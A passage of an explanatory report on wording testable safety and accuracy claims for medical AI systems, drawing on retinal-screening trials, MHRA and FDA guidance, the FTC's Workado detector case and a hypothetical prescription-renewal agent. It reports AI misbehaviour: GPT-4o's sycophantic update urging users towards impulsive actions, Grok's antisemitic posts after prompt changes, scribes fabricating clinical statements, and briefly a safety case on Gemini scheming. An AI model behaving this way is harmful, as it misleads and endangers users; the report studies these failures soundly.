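| Specificity | 87% | 91.4%, lower limit 88.2%: met | 88.6%, lower limit 85.2%: missed |

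The trial enrolled 531 people at seven sites in the United States and one in Israel. The primary test used a single photograph per eye, so the company could declare the study a success. The protocol called for at least 66 diseased patients, but the analysis had 57, of whom the software found 53. One more miss would have put the lower limit at about 81%, and the claim would have failed. With two photographs per eye, the software found one more diseased patient but raised 46 false alarms instead of 35, and it missed the specificity goal by about seven false alarms.

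AEYE Health acknowledged the failure in its summary but argued that it didn't matter. The company said that lower specificity leads to unnecessary referrals, which do not involve "any risks", and that most clinics would probably choose the simpler option of taking one photograph anyway. The instructions for use therefore allow both methods, and the FDA cleared the device.

The argument has some merit, because people with diabetes are supposed to have their eyes examined every year, so a needless referral does them little harm. But the company also wrote that the software would not miss patients who have the disease, when with two photographs it had just missed three out of 57. The company also made its argument only after it had the result. If 87% was important enough to put in the protocol, the protocol should also have stated what would happen if the result fell short. A criterion that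 a company can fail and still carry on as planned is a target, which is weaker than a falsifying condition.

It also matters when a company fixes its criteria. The summary describes AEYE Health's goals as pre-defined, and they may well have been, but the protocol that states them is version 3.4, dated 24 November 2021, the month enrolment ended. A reader would need an earlier version to check. In September 2023, six years after the last patient enrolled, Digital Diagnostics also amended IDx-DR's protocol to add a separate analysis of macular oedema. The company had registered in version 1 how the reading centre would identify the oedema, which left less room to pick a flattering definition. But it already had the results when it added the analysis, so it could not register a prediction about them.

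### Results from routine use

In the nine years since the IDx-DR trial, researchers have tested automated retinal screening in many ordinary clinics. *From validation to public health impact* (2026) cites Joseph and colleagues' synthesis of 34 such studies, with a pooled sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 89%. Those figures are for gradable images only, which leaves out a large share of the patients in some clinics.

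*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the system on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. The staff couldn't obtain photographs from 10.5% of them, and the software rejected the photographs of another 26.1%. The remaining 63.4% got a result, compared with 96.1% in the American trial.

Much of that gap probably comes from the controls. The German staff used no eye drops and could not retake photographs that the software rejected, because the researchers wanted to imitate a busy practice. In the American trial, operators could make three attempts, then dilate the pupils and make three more. The software accepted the first attempt for only 64.7% of the American patients, almost the same share as in Germany. The match may be partly luck, since the two groups of patients were so different, but it suggests that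 a clinic without retakes or drops should not expect a rate close to 96%.

None of this refutes the claim in the table. The German patients were between 8 and 92 years old, some had already had laser treatment, and the staff took some of the photographs with a Zeiss camera. Those conditions are outside the American label.

Among the German patients who got a result, the software's grade matched that of an ophthalmologist who examined the dilated eye in 54.2% of cases, was more severe in 41.0% and milder in 4.8%. Only two patients with severe retinopathy received a milder grade. Some of the disagreement may come from the ophthalmologists' errors, since a single doctor examined each patient and nobody checked the grade, whereas the American trial used three readers and a majority vote. Hunfeld and colleagues still conclude that a physician should supervise the system, particularly because of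 its false alarms.

They also followed a medical student who was learning to use the camera. The software rejected 46.9% of the student's sets of photographs on the first day and none by the fourth. After a 196-day break during the pandemic, it rejected 18.8%. IDx-DR's claim lists operator training as a control, but the trial lasted only seven months and the operators trained once, at the start. In a clinic where staff use the camera a few times a year, the effect of that training may have worn off.

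*Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) also lists missing images, low-quality images and software not adapted to local needs as problems for real-world screening.

Other field results look worse than they are because they use a different severity threshold. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (2026) reports that DAIRET, another automated system, has a sensitivity of 59.5% for any retinopathy, including the mild cases that IDx-DR is supposed to clear. That figure isn't directly comparable with IDx-DR's 87%, which excludes those mild cases.

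## Stating the intended use and the people covered

Intended use and population are the first of the ten blanks because they determine which cases belong in the test and which failures count against the claim. The law in Great Britain requires makers of medical software to state both in writing, as the NHS's *Writing the intended purpose statement for software medical devices* (2023) explains. Their regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), publishes advice on doing so.

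The MHRA's *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023) asks for four elements: what the device does, which patients it is for, who operates it, and the environment it works in, including the other software around it. For an AI agent it helps to divide these further and to write the exclusions last. The supplier of the renewal agent might write:

1. *Task*: renewing, at the same dose, a medicine that one of the clinic's doctors has already prescribed.
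2. *User*: the patient who makes the request, and the nurse who handles any request the agent passes on.
3. *Person affected*: an adult registered with the clinic. This may not be the user, since a daughter may order her father's tablets.
4. *Setting*: a general practice whose records list each patient's diagnoses, allergies and current medicines.
5. *Language*: English.
6. *Input*: a typed message through the clinic's website, together with the patient's record.
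7. *Exclusions*: children, pregnant patients, controlled drugs, voicemails, and requests to start a medicine or change a dose.

Language isn't on the MHRA's list, but it matters for any system that reads free text.

Makers need to write out the exclusions because the MHRA assumes the largest possible population if they don't fully specify one, and they then need evidence for all of it. A supplier that wrote only "patients" would have to show that the agent is safe for newborns. The agency regards an inadequately defined purpose as a potentially serious failure to meet the requirements for a device, partly because nobody can design a good trial around an ambiguous purpose. Its rule of thumb is to ask whether a trial could show that the device performs well enough for the stated purpose.

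The MHRA's guidance includes an imaginary eye-screening product whose maker offers it for monitoring "patients with diabetes" and alerting users when to refer them, but the software was trained only on data from people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes. In the MHRA's rewrite, trained optometrists use it with a named make of scanner to help identify stage 1 retinopathy in adults of that age with confirmed type 2 diabetes, with at least 97% sensitivity and 88% specificity. A trial could refute the rewritten claim, but the claim still omits two points from the MHRA's own commentary. The MHRA wants people with type 1 diabetes explicitly excluded, and it treats a community optometrist and a hospital consultant as different cases.

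### The Workado case

Until June 2024, the Arizona company Workado advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate (98.3% in some ads) on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. It also told customers it had trained the tool on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries. Most of its customers were marketers, advertisers, students and other writers.

The US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint* gives a different account. Workado had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Two students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and used no text from GPT-4, Claude or Bard. Workado took its figure from the students' test on academic text.

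That figure was roughly right for academic text. Sivesind and Winje, in *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, report 98.2% accuracy on abstracts. The FTC took the figures for other text from the students' published results too:

| | Research abstracts | Non-academic text |
|---|---|---|
| All texts classified correctly | 98.2% | 74.5% at best |
| AI-written texts caught | 99.7% | 53.2% |
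| Human-written texts cleared | about 97% | about 96% |

The last row is a calculation that assumes people wrote half the texts in each test and that both figures for non-academic text come from the same test. If so, the detector correctly classified human writing almost as reliably in non-academic text as in academic text, and nearly all of the decline was in catching AI text.

The FTC blurred this distinction in its press release, which gave 53% as the accuracy on general-purpose content and called the product "no better than a coin toss". That description is fair for a marketer who wants to know whether the detector would flag a piece of AI-written copy, but too harsh for the tool's overall accuracy, which was 74.5% at best. Workado's 98% claim was wrong for its customers on either measure.

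Even the lower figures may not apply to them. The "non-academic text" was probably introductions to Wikipedia articles, the students' only other dataset, and advertisements are written differently. The students also offered a version trained on both kinds of text. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Sivesind and Winje give it 0.997 for Wikipedia text and 0.829 for abstracts. Workado could have used that version, but it would still have needed to specify which kind of text its number applied to.

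The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 21 August 2025 settled the case. It binds Workado for 20 years, with these main terms:

- The company may not make any claim about how well its detectors work unless the claim is not misleading and it already holds competent and reliable evidence for it.
- It must keep the evidence, including the test data, the steps it took to keep training data out of the tests, and its reasons for thinking that the test data suit the expected uses.
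- It must email its subscribers about the settlement.
- It must report on its compliance after one year and annually for three years after that.

Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order contains no fine, although each later violation could cost the company up to $53,088. Two advocacy groups asked for independent testing of the detector, and the FTC declined. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes an earlier draft that would have required Workado to post a description of its evidence on its website. The final order omits that requirement, so a customer still can't easily check which population a new number applies to.

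US policy has since moved towards lighter regulation of AI, but the FTC still brings this kind of case. According to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, the agency has cut back enforcement over AI products' capabilities but continues to pursue companies that make false statements about them.

### Checking that the test cases match

The FTC demanded that Workado keep a written record of why its test data suit the expected uses, and any supplier could usefully keep one. To write it, the supplier can go through the scope item by item and compare each group's share of the test set with its share of the cases the system will be used on.

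Suppose the renewal agent makes 0.3 errors per 1,000 requests in English and 3 per 1,000 in other languages. If 3% of the test requests were in other languages, the overall error rate is about 0.4 per 1,000, well within a limit of 1. In a clinic where 30% of requests are in other languages, the same agent makes about 1.1 errors per 1,000 and exceeds the limit. The supplier can correct for a different mix by weighting each group's rate by its share of requests in the clinic, provided the test included enough cases from each group to estimate its rate. The claim should exclude any group with no test cases.

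It is easy to count the ages and languages a test covers, but harder to notice that the people operating the system were unusually skilled. The MHRA guidance describes a fictional product that helps family doctors spot gall bladder cancer on ultrasound in patients aged 18 to 70. Its test images came from specialist radiographers at one leading hospital with one type of scanner. The patients were aged 43 to 79, and more than 80% were women. The maker has to both study whether family doctors can use the product and narrow the age range to 45 to 75, which delays authorisation by two years. This fixes the mismatch in users and ages, but the example doesn't mention the shortage of men again.

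A real product produced a similar mismatch in 2026. TORTUS is an AI scribe that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Its maker offers it only for documentation, not for diagnosis or treatment decisions. In its chapter of the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), the company measured how often notes went beyond that purpose. It used a language model to find statements with no basis in the consultation and classify whether each could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. A note counted as going beyond the purpose if it contained at least one unsupported statement that could affect such a decision.

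The company tried two safeguards. One compares the draft with the transcript and removes or rewrites unsupported statements. The other screens any extra text the clinician types for instructions outside the product's purpose.

| Safeguards switched on | Simulated notes out of scope | Real notes out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Screen on typed text only | 42% | 30% |
| Check against transcript only | 13% | 17% |
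| Both | 10% | 20% |

With both safeguards on, the rate was twice as high in real consultations as in simulated ones. A supplier that had tested only in simulation could have claimed a rate of 10% in good faith and been wrong.

The two sets of consultations differed in several ways, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences. The company had added text to every simulated consultation to push the scribe off course, for example by asking for a likely diagnosis. Only 15% of the real consultations included any typed text, and clinicians rarely tried to misdirect the scribe, so the screen had no significant effect there. The simulated cases also leaned heavily towards infections, while heart and circulatory conditions were the largest group in real use. The actors and volunteers probably also spoke more clearly than patients do.

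The percentages also depend on a strict definition. In one flagged note, the scribe had invented a line advising the patient to seek help if symptoms got worse. This error could matter if the patient later sued, but few people would call it a diagnosis.

### Systems that can do more than their stated task

Unlike a retinal scanner, a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots and scribes, can write a referral letter and do many other tasks, whether or not its maker intended it to. The MHRA held a workshop on this on 5 February 2026 as part of the AI Airlock, a programme in which the agency tests its rules on real products. The participants came from industry, medicine, regulation and academia, and included patient representatives. Besides TORTUS, they discussed Nu, a chatbot from the online health provider Numan that coaches people who are trying to lose weight.

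According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which is not a statement of the agency's policy, participants had trouble with the vocabulary from the start. They thought that advice to walk 10,000 steps a day, which sounds like a lifestyle tip, might be medical advice for somebody taking obesity medication. They also couldn't say exactly where information becomes diagnosis. Current rules don't make clear whether a chatbot telling a user "you have low iron" or "you are anaemic" is giving a diagnosis.

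The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) also says that participants gave weight to disclaimers and particular words in the purpose statement when they considered the product in the abstract, but went mostly by what the product did when they saw concrete scenarios. The Nu example showed why a purpose statement can go out of date even if nobody changes its wording. Explaining blood results, remembering past conversations and tailoring advice to a condition might each seem harmless, but participants felt that together they turned a wellness coach into something closer to a medical device.

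Participants recommended that makers build limits on use into the product, for example by restricting answers to a list of approved uses or switching off diagnostic outputs in tools that aren't meant for diagnosis. They also wanted makers to watch performance data and customer reviews for signs of use outside the stated purpose, and to avoid names like "Clinical Companion" for non-clinical tools. They wanted the MHRA to provide more objective terms, thresholds for what counts as diagnosis, and a way to report devices that people use outside their purpose. The MHRA later recommended in its programme report that makers periodically review their products' scope, looking at combinations of features as well as each new one. It will also consider publishing purpose statements alongside device registrations, which would let a clinic compare a device's statement with its advertising.

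The participants saw a drawback to strict boundaries. A patient whose regulated app declines a question can ask a general-purpose chatbot that has no such limits. The participants said that unregulated models should stop giving medical advice. The MHRA can't make that happen alone, because products that don't qualify as medical devices are outside its remit. Since a refusal can also lead to harm, until that happens a supplier should count the patients its agent turns away and find out where they go.

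### Scope that leaves out the real users

The MHRA advises being more specific when in doubt. A supplier can follow that advice in bad faith by narrowing the claim to easy cases while the product still serves everyone. Suppose the renewal agent's small print limits the claim to adults who take a single medicine and have no kidney or liver disease. Of every 1,000 requests at the clinic, 400 come from such patients, and the agent's error rate on these is 0.2 per 1,000. Its error rate on the other 600 is 4 per 1,000. The supplier's claim of "at most 1 in 1,000" is true for the patients it covers, but the rate for the whole clinic is about 2.5 per 1,000, and almost all the errors affect patients the claim leaves out.

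A narrow scope can be honest. The gall bladder product's maker cut its age range because it lacked evidence, and planned a study of younger patients to fill the gap. But it matters what happens when an excluded person tries to use the product anyway. IDx-DR's label excludes patients with visual symptoms, and a clinic can apply that rule by asking about symptoms before anyone takes a photograph. The renewal agent in the example, by contrast, accepts an excluded patient's request and renews the medicine.

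The law makes it harder for makers to advertise a product widely and then exclude people in the manual, because sales materials count towards the intended purpose under both British device law and the EU's AI Act. The Act's definition also covers the context and conditions of use, and draws on the maker's technical documentation. The MHRA's *Guidance on Ambient Voice Technology-Enabled Products* (2026) gives the example of a scribe whose maker describes it as administrative and warns that it doesn't replace diagnosis. The product is still a medical device because its sales material promotes a feature that suggests diagnoses.

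To fix a claim that is too narrow, the supplier should start with what people will predictably do. The AI Act calls this "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. At the clinic, a parent may order a child's inhaler through the parent's own account, or a patient's personal AI assistant may send the same request five times. Patients with several medicines, by contrast, are ordinary users of a repeat-prescription service, so the supplier should test the agent on them and include them in the claim.

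The claim should state what keeps out the people and requests it does not cover. The MHRA ranks warnings as the weakest way of reducing risk, after safer design and other protective measures, so a notice reading "not for children" is a poor way to exclude them. It would be better for the system to compare the name on the request with the patient's record, look up the date of birth and send anything doubtful to the nurse. The supplier can test this by submitting 200 requests for children's medicines and counting how many get through.

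Staged attempts reveal only the leaks that somebody thought of, as TORTUS found with its screen on typed text, so the supplier also needs to measure how often real use falls outside the scope. A nurse could review 500 randomly chosen requests each month. Suppose 30 are out of scope, and the agent passed on 24 of them but renewed the other six. Then 6% of requests are out of scope, and the agent wrongly handles 1.2% of all requests itself. At a clinic with 10,000 requests a year, that makes about 120 renewals to which the published error rate doesn't apply. A reader needs both percentages next to the error rate, because a high first figure probably means the supplier has misjudged who its users are, while a high second figure means the agent is handling too many requests that it should pass on.

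The AI Act will require some of this for the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires the maker to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, those instructions must also cover the intended purpose, circumstances that could change the accuracy, and known or foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. They must describe performance for particular groups of people "when appropriate", which is open to interpretation.

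These duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products covered by other EU safety laws (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Even then, Article 13 won't require a maker to state how often people use the system outside its purpose, so a clinic that wants the figure should ask for it in the contract.

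## Stating the version and configuration

A claim can specify its patients and tasks exactly and still not identify the system it describes. The supplier of the renewal agent may rent its language model from another company, write the instructions itself and let each clinic connect its own records. The model, the instructions and the connected records can each change while the product keeps the same name.

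### Why a model's results do not carry over to an agent

Suppose a rival supplier builds its own renewal agent on a model whose maker says it overlooks 1 in 100 contraindications when it has the patient's full record. In the clinic, 20 of every 1,000 requests are for a medicine the patient should no longer take. If the maker's figure held there, the agent would wrongly renew 0.2 of every 1,000 requests.

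But the agent gets the record through a search tool, which fails to return the relevant entry for 1 in 20 of these patients. The model can't spot a contraindication it never receives, so these failures add one wrong renewal per 1,000, for a total of about 1.2. A filter that checks each renewal might lower the rate, but if it relies on the same search results, it will catch some of the model's mistakes but none caused by missing entries. The supplier can find out the agent's error rate only by testing the whole agent.

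Few makers of agents publish such tests. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public information on 30 widely used general-purpose agents up to the end of 2025. Nearly all of them run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The makers of 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and 23 agents had no public information about outside testing. Only four had their own system card (a maker's public report on a system's risks and test results): ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A case study in the same paper counts only two. Makers published capability test scores for nine of the 30 agents.

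Some of these companies may have tested more than they published. The researchers gave them four weeks to correct the entries, and only four companies offered substantive comments. The index leaves out specialised agents, so it doesn't show whether makers of medical agents do better. A year earlier, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had found a similar gap, with ample information about what agents can do but little about their safety. The two surveys chose agents by different criteria, so comparing them can't show whether disclosure is improving.

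### What the configuration record should hold

To say which agent a claim covers, the supplier needs a dated record of everything that could change the agent's behaviour. In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the features of these devices that the FDA expects to change over time include the underlying model, prompts, retrieval strategies, guardrails, user interface and orchestration logic (the code that decides what the system does next).

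For the renewal agent, the record could look like this:

| Item | What to write down | A change that could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | The fixed, dated version of the model, not just its family name | The model's maker retrains it and keeps the name |
| System prompt | The standing instructions, in full, as the model receives them | A new line discourages referrals to the nurse |
| Tools | Each program the agent can call, its version, and the code that links them | The record search returns ten entries instead of fifty |
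| Permissions | What the agent's accounts can read, send and order | The pharmacy account gains access to controlled drugs |
| Memory | What the agent keeps between requests, and for how long | The agent reuses an old note that a patient has no allergies |
| Data sources | Each database, with its date | The list of drug interactions goes out of date |
| Controls | Each filter, limit and human review, with its settings | The clinic passes fewer doubtful requests to the nurse |
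| Sampling settings | Temperature and similar settings, which govern how much chance affects the model's output | A higher temperature makes answers to the same request vary more |

One version number for the whole product isn't enough. In 2022 the maker of IDx-DR, an eye-screening system, replaced version 2.0 with version 2.3. The FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces lists three separately numbered programs for each version. Version 2.0 contained analysis software 2.1.1, server program 1.1.2 and program 3.2.0 (3.3.0 elsewhere in the summary) for the clinic's computer. Version 2.3 displays the analysis software's number on the clinic's screen, so staff can compare it with the number in the claim.

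Some customers can't complete even the first row. Staufer and colleagues report that HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to build their own agents, selects an OpenAI model automatically. A business that uses it would have to ask HubSpot which snapshot handled a given request. Another nine of the 30 agents let customers choose among models from different makers, so two customers of the same product can run different models.

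### How one safety case words its claim

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a trial safety case for an imaginary company, RobotCorp. The company makes robots that share a workspace with people, and wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software. The top claim is that RobotCorp's "coding agent instance" has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

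The word "instance" makes this a claim about an agent, which Barrett and colleagues define by the model version, the scaffold (the software around the model) and the set of permissions. RobotCorp takes responsibility for that combination. The case relies on the model as Google supplies it, but RobotCorp doesn't vouch for the model itself.

The claim also covers any updates during the three months, but a change to the model version, scaffold or permissions, such as a move to Gemini 2.6, triggers a new validation. Until the updated agent passes, it can propose code but can't merge it into the product. The same rule would suit the renewal agent, which could draft renewals for a nurse to send while the supplier retests it.

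Three parts of the wording need more work. The definition of the instance doesn't mention memory or data sources, although Barrett and colleagues warn that memory and accumulated context might give an agent abilities that the tested model lacked. The time limit is also unclear, because the claim is about harm in the next three months but the definition counts harm over the lifetime of the robots. It is hard to tell whether an injury in the fifth year would refute the claim. Finally, they list the figure of 1 in 10,000 as an open problem, because they have neither derived it nor assessed how confident anyone should be in it. A supplier could borrow the structure of the claim, but would need to justify its own number.

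### Conditions of use for a component

The RobotCorp team first tried to reuse a safety case from Google DeepMind, which argued that Gemini 2.5 was unable to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims). The case covered deployment inside Google and assumed Google's own oversight, but a customer "acquires the AI, not the oversight environment", as Barrett and colleagues put it. They also took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's threshold, so even a flawless case would not have addressed a $50 million loss.

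Barrett and colleagues propose that model makers publish the conditions under which a claim about the model holds and what the customer must do to meet them. Suppliers of safety-critical parts already do this in other industries. Electronic components certified under the industrial standard IEC 61508 come with a safety manual. In the car industry, ISO 26262 lets a supplier develop a part without a particular car in mind if the supplier states its assumptions about how the part will be used. The railway standard EN 50129 calls the equivalent "safety application conditions". Barrett and colleagues also want model makers to describe known types of failure and to tie published test results to an identified configuration. They say that developers of the most advanced models don't currently provide such component cases.

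For the rival renewal agent, the model's maker might promise at most 1 missed contraindication in 100 if the tested snapshot runs at temperature zero and receives the complete record in English. The rival supplier could then see that its search tool violates the last condition. A general-purpose model has too many uses for its maker to write conditions for each, so this approach works best for narrow claims about common tasks.

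Published conditions would save the supplier some testing, but the supplier would still have to test the finished agent. The FDA's discussion paper considers a master file on a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which others build products. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing one would not authorise the model for use in any device, and that the device's maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently.

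### Two changes behind an unchanged name

OpenAI put its GPT-4o model into ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to it within a year, all under the same name. An update in April 2025 made the model sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company's own account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives these dates:

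- *24–25 April*: OpenAI rolled out the update.
- *27 April*: it concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed the system prompt late that night.
- *28 April*: it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

In less than a week, someone using "GPT-4o" could have had the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions, and an older model again.

Before OpenAI released the update, its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also examined several changes separately, including new ways of using user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each looked beneficial alone, but the company's early assessment was that they may have caused the problem in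 combination. A supplier that changes both its prompt and its search tool should likewise test them together, even if each has passed its own test.

OpenAI didn't proactively announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle. Anyone who had written a safety claim about ChatGPT would have had little warning that the system had changed. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

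In the second case, Elon Musk's company xAI blamed the instructions given to its chatbot, Grok, and BOOM quotes it as saying that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Grok replies to posts on the social network X, and on 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced the posts to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before, which brought back some discarded instructions. One was that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and another was to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. The update was live for 16 hours.

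xAI found the responsible lines by removing instructions and observing what changed. The faulty update was to code upstream of the chatbot, so an inspector who checked only the approved prompt file might have found nothing wrong. This is why the record should contain the instructions as the model receives them.

xAI had also changed Grok's instructions on purpose at about the same time. Fortune (2025) reports that the new version told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views if it could substantiate them. With two changes so close together, an outsider can't tell how much each contributed. The deliberate edits had effects of their own, according to tests by the New York Times. The Decoder reports that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the test questions, mostly through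 simple changes to the prompt.

A few days later, xAI said that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, had searched the internet and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" (quoted in Willison, 2025). xAI changed the prompts again and published them. Nobody can keep the web's content fixed, so a claim about an agent that searches it should name the search tool as a data source and state limits on what the agent may do with the results.

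### What to do after a change

The simplest rule is that the claim lapses after any change. Until the supplier retests the agent, the claim is neither supported nor refuted. Nobody has to judge whether the change matters, and OpenAI's experience with its "fairly subtle" update suggests that such judgements are unreliable. However, the rule gives the supplier a reason to postpone useful changes, such as a security fix or a new list of drug interactions.

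Lee and colleagues point out that outside companies may update a model without notice, so the system's owner can't assume that the configuration is still the one that was tested. The supplier should ask the model's maker for a fixed snapshot and advance notice of its retirement. If the maker offers neither, the claim should include the test dates and lapse as soon as the supplier detects a change.

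A partial retest is cheaper. Digital Diagnostics used one when it updated IDx-DR from version 2.0 to 2.3. The main change was a new classifier that decides whether the photographs are good enough to analyse. Instead of recruiting new patients, the company ran the new software on photographs from the 2017 trial, which had usable images and a reference diagnosis for 850 participants.

| | Version 2.0 | Version 2.3 |
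|---|---|---|
| Patients who got a result | 819 of 850 (96.4%) | 809 of 850 (95.2%) |
| Diseased patients flagged, among those with a result | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 171 of 195 (87.7%) |
| Other patients cleared, among those with a result | 556 of 621 (89.5%) | 553 of 614 (90.1%) |
| Diseased patients flagged, if no result counts as a miss | 173 of 203 (85.2%) | 171 of 203 (84.2%) |

Sensitivity rose slightly even though the new version flagged two fewer diseased patients, because three fewer of them got a result at all. If a missing result counts as a miss, sensitivity fell by a percentage point. The lower end of its confidence interval is then 78.5%, still above the original limit of 75%. (The paper on the original trial implies 208 diseased patients, five more than this summary counts.)

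Since both versions analysed the same patients, any difference must come from the software, which is an advantage over a small new trial. But the old photographs can't fully show how the new classifier will work in a clinic. During the trial, staff retook photographs when version 2.0 rejected them. With version 2.3 they would have retaken different ones, so the share of patients who got a result might have been higher or lower. Developers may also fit the software to a test set that is reused, even unintentionally. And photographs can't test a new screen layout, so the company separately checked that newcomers who had been given the standard training could take good pictures with the new interface.

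The submission was dated 21 September 2021, and the FDA cleared version 2.3 on 17 June 2022, almost nine months later. Makers who expect frequent updates can now ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, their effects, and how the maker will develop, test and introduce them. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

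The guidance isn't binding, but according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the changes in an authorised plan must be specific, limited and verifiable, and the maker must carry them out exactly as the plan specifies. A change that isn't in the plan, or that fails the plan's acceptance criteria, needs a new submission.

The renewal agent's supplier could adopt a similar plan even where no regulator requires one. For example, the plan could let the supplier replace the list of drug interactions every month. After each replacement, the supplier would rerun 300 stored requests that the agent should stop, and restore the old list if the agent let through any request it had previously stopped. However, a plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw, and the stored requests may miss errors that the new list introduces elsewhere.

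The supplier doesn't have to treat all changes alike. A plan would suit the monthly list. For a new search tool, the supplier could run a partial retest on stored requests, provided it reruns the searches instead of reusing the old results. If the model's maker retires the snapshot, the claim should lapse, and the agent should only draft renewals until the supplier has fully retested it.

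## Stating the hazard, the limit and the controls

Once the clinic knows exactly which agent it is testing, it should set the claim's limit on wrong renewals rather than injuries. Wrong renewals are more common, and a reviewer can find them in the agent's log. Injuries are so rare that one clinic could wait years for a useful number. They are also hard to attribute to a wrong renewal, since a patient with an ulcer who bleeds after one might have bled anyway.

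### From harm to a countable event

Two reviewers who have never met should be able to apply the definition and count the same cases. The supplier of the renewal agent might write:

> A wrong renewal is an order that reaches the pharmacy even though the patient's record, at the time of the order, contains something the clinic's drug reference lists as a contraindication to that medicine. An order doesn't count if a doctor had already recorded a decision to accept the risk.

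Each part of the claim settles a question that people would otherwise argue about after an error. Orders that the nurse stops don't count, so the rate measures the agent together with its controls. An allergy that a doctor discovers the following week doesn't count either. The claim includes the exception because doctors sometimes prescribe a contraindicated drug when the alternatives are worse.

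Wrong renewals differ in how much damage they can do, so the supplier also needs grades, with an example of each:

| Grade | What could happen if nobody caught the error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | Death, lasting injury or a stay in hospital | A blood thinner for a patient with a bleeding ulcer |
| Moderate | An illness that needs treatment but clears up fully | A thiazide water tablet for a patient with gout, which can set off a painful attack |
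| Minor | Discomfort that passes without treatment | A skin cream for a patient who once had a mild rash from one of its ingredients |

The middle column describes what could happen because the actual outcome depends on luck. If errors were graded by outcome, the same mistake would be severe in one patient and harmless in the next. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a 2024 pilot of an AI scribe in which physicians likewise rated each error in a draft note from 0 to 5 by its potential to harm the patient if nobody corrected it.

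A coarser scale is easier to apply. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, from a Japanese general hospital, uses two grades and classes an error as major if it affects diagnosis or treatment. The AI-drafted summaries contained 19 hallucinations, which are statements the source material doesn't support, and 10 of them were major. Five of the six fabrications were major, compared with five of the 12 statements that got the context wrong. The summaries also left out one important fact. The researchers classed this omission as a major error but counted it separately from the hallucinations, so a supplier that advertised only a hallucination rate would not have to disclose it.

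The supplier shouldn't assign the grades alone. Two pharmacists could grade each suspect renewal separately, without knowing which version of the agent produced it, and a third could settle any disagreement. The supplier should publish how often the first two disagreed. If one pharmacist finds two wrong renewals in a sample and the other finds five, whether the claim holds may depend on whose grades are used.

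The judges also shouldn't drop cases because somebody else was to blame. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine a fleet of robotaxis that other cars hit from behind twice as often as they hit human drivers. The driver behind is at fault every time, so none of these crashes count against the fleet, although its abrupt braking may be causing them. Koopman and Widen want companies to report all crashes as well as at-fault crashes. The renewal agent's supplier should likewise count a wrong renewal even if the nurse ought to have stopped it.

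A count also needs a unit of exposure, meaning the thing it is divided by. Researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, point out that public crash reports on automated vehicles lack measures such as miles travelled, so nobody can turn them into rates. The renewal agent's supplier has more units to choose from than requests and patients. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 requests are for a medicine the patient should no longer take, and that the agent wrongly renews one of these:

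- Per request, the rate is 1 in 1,000.
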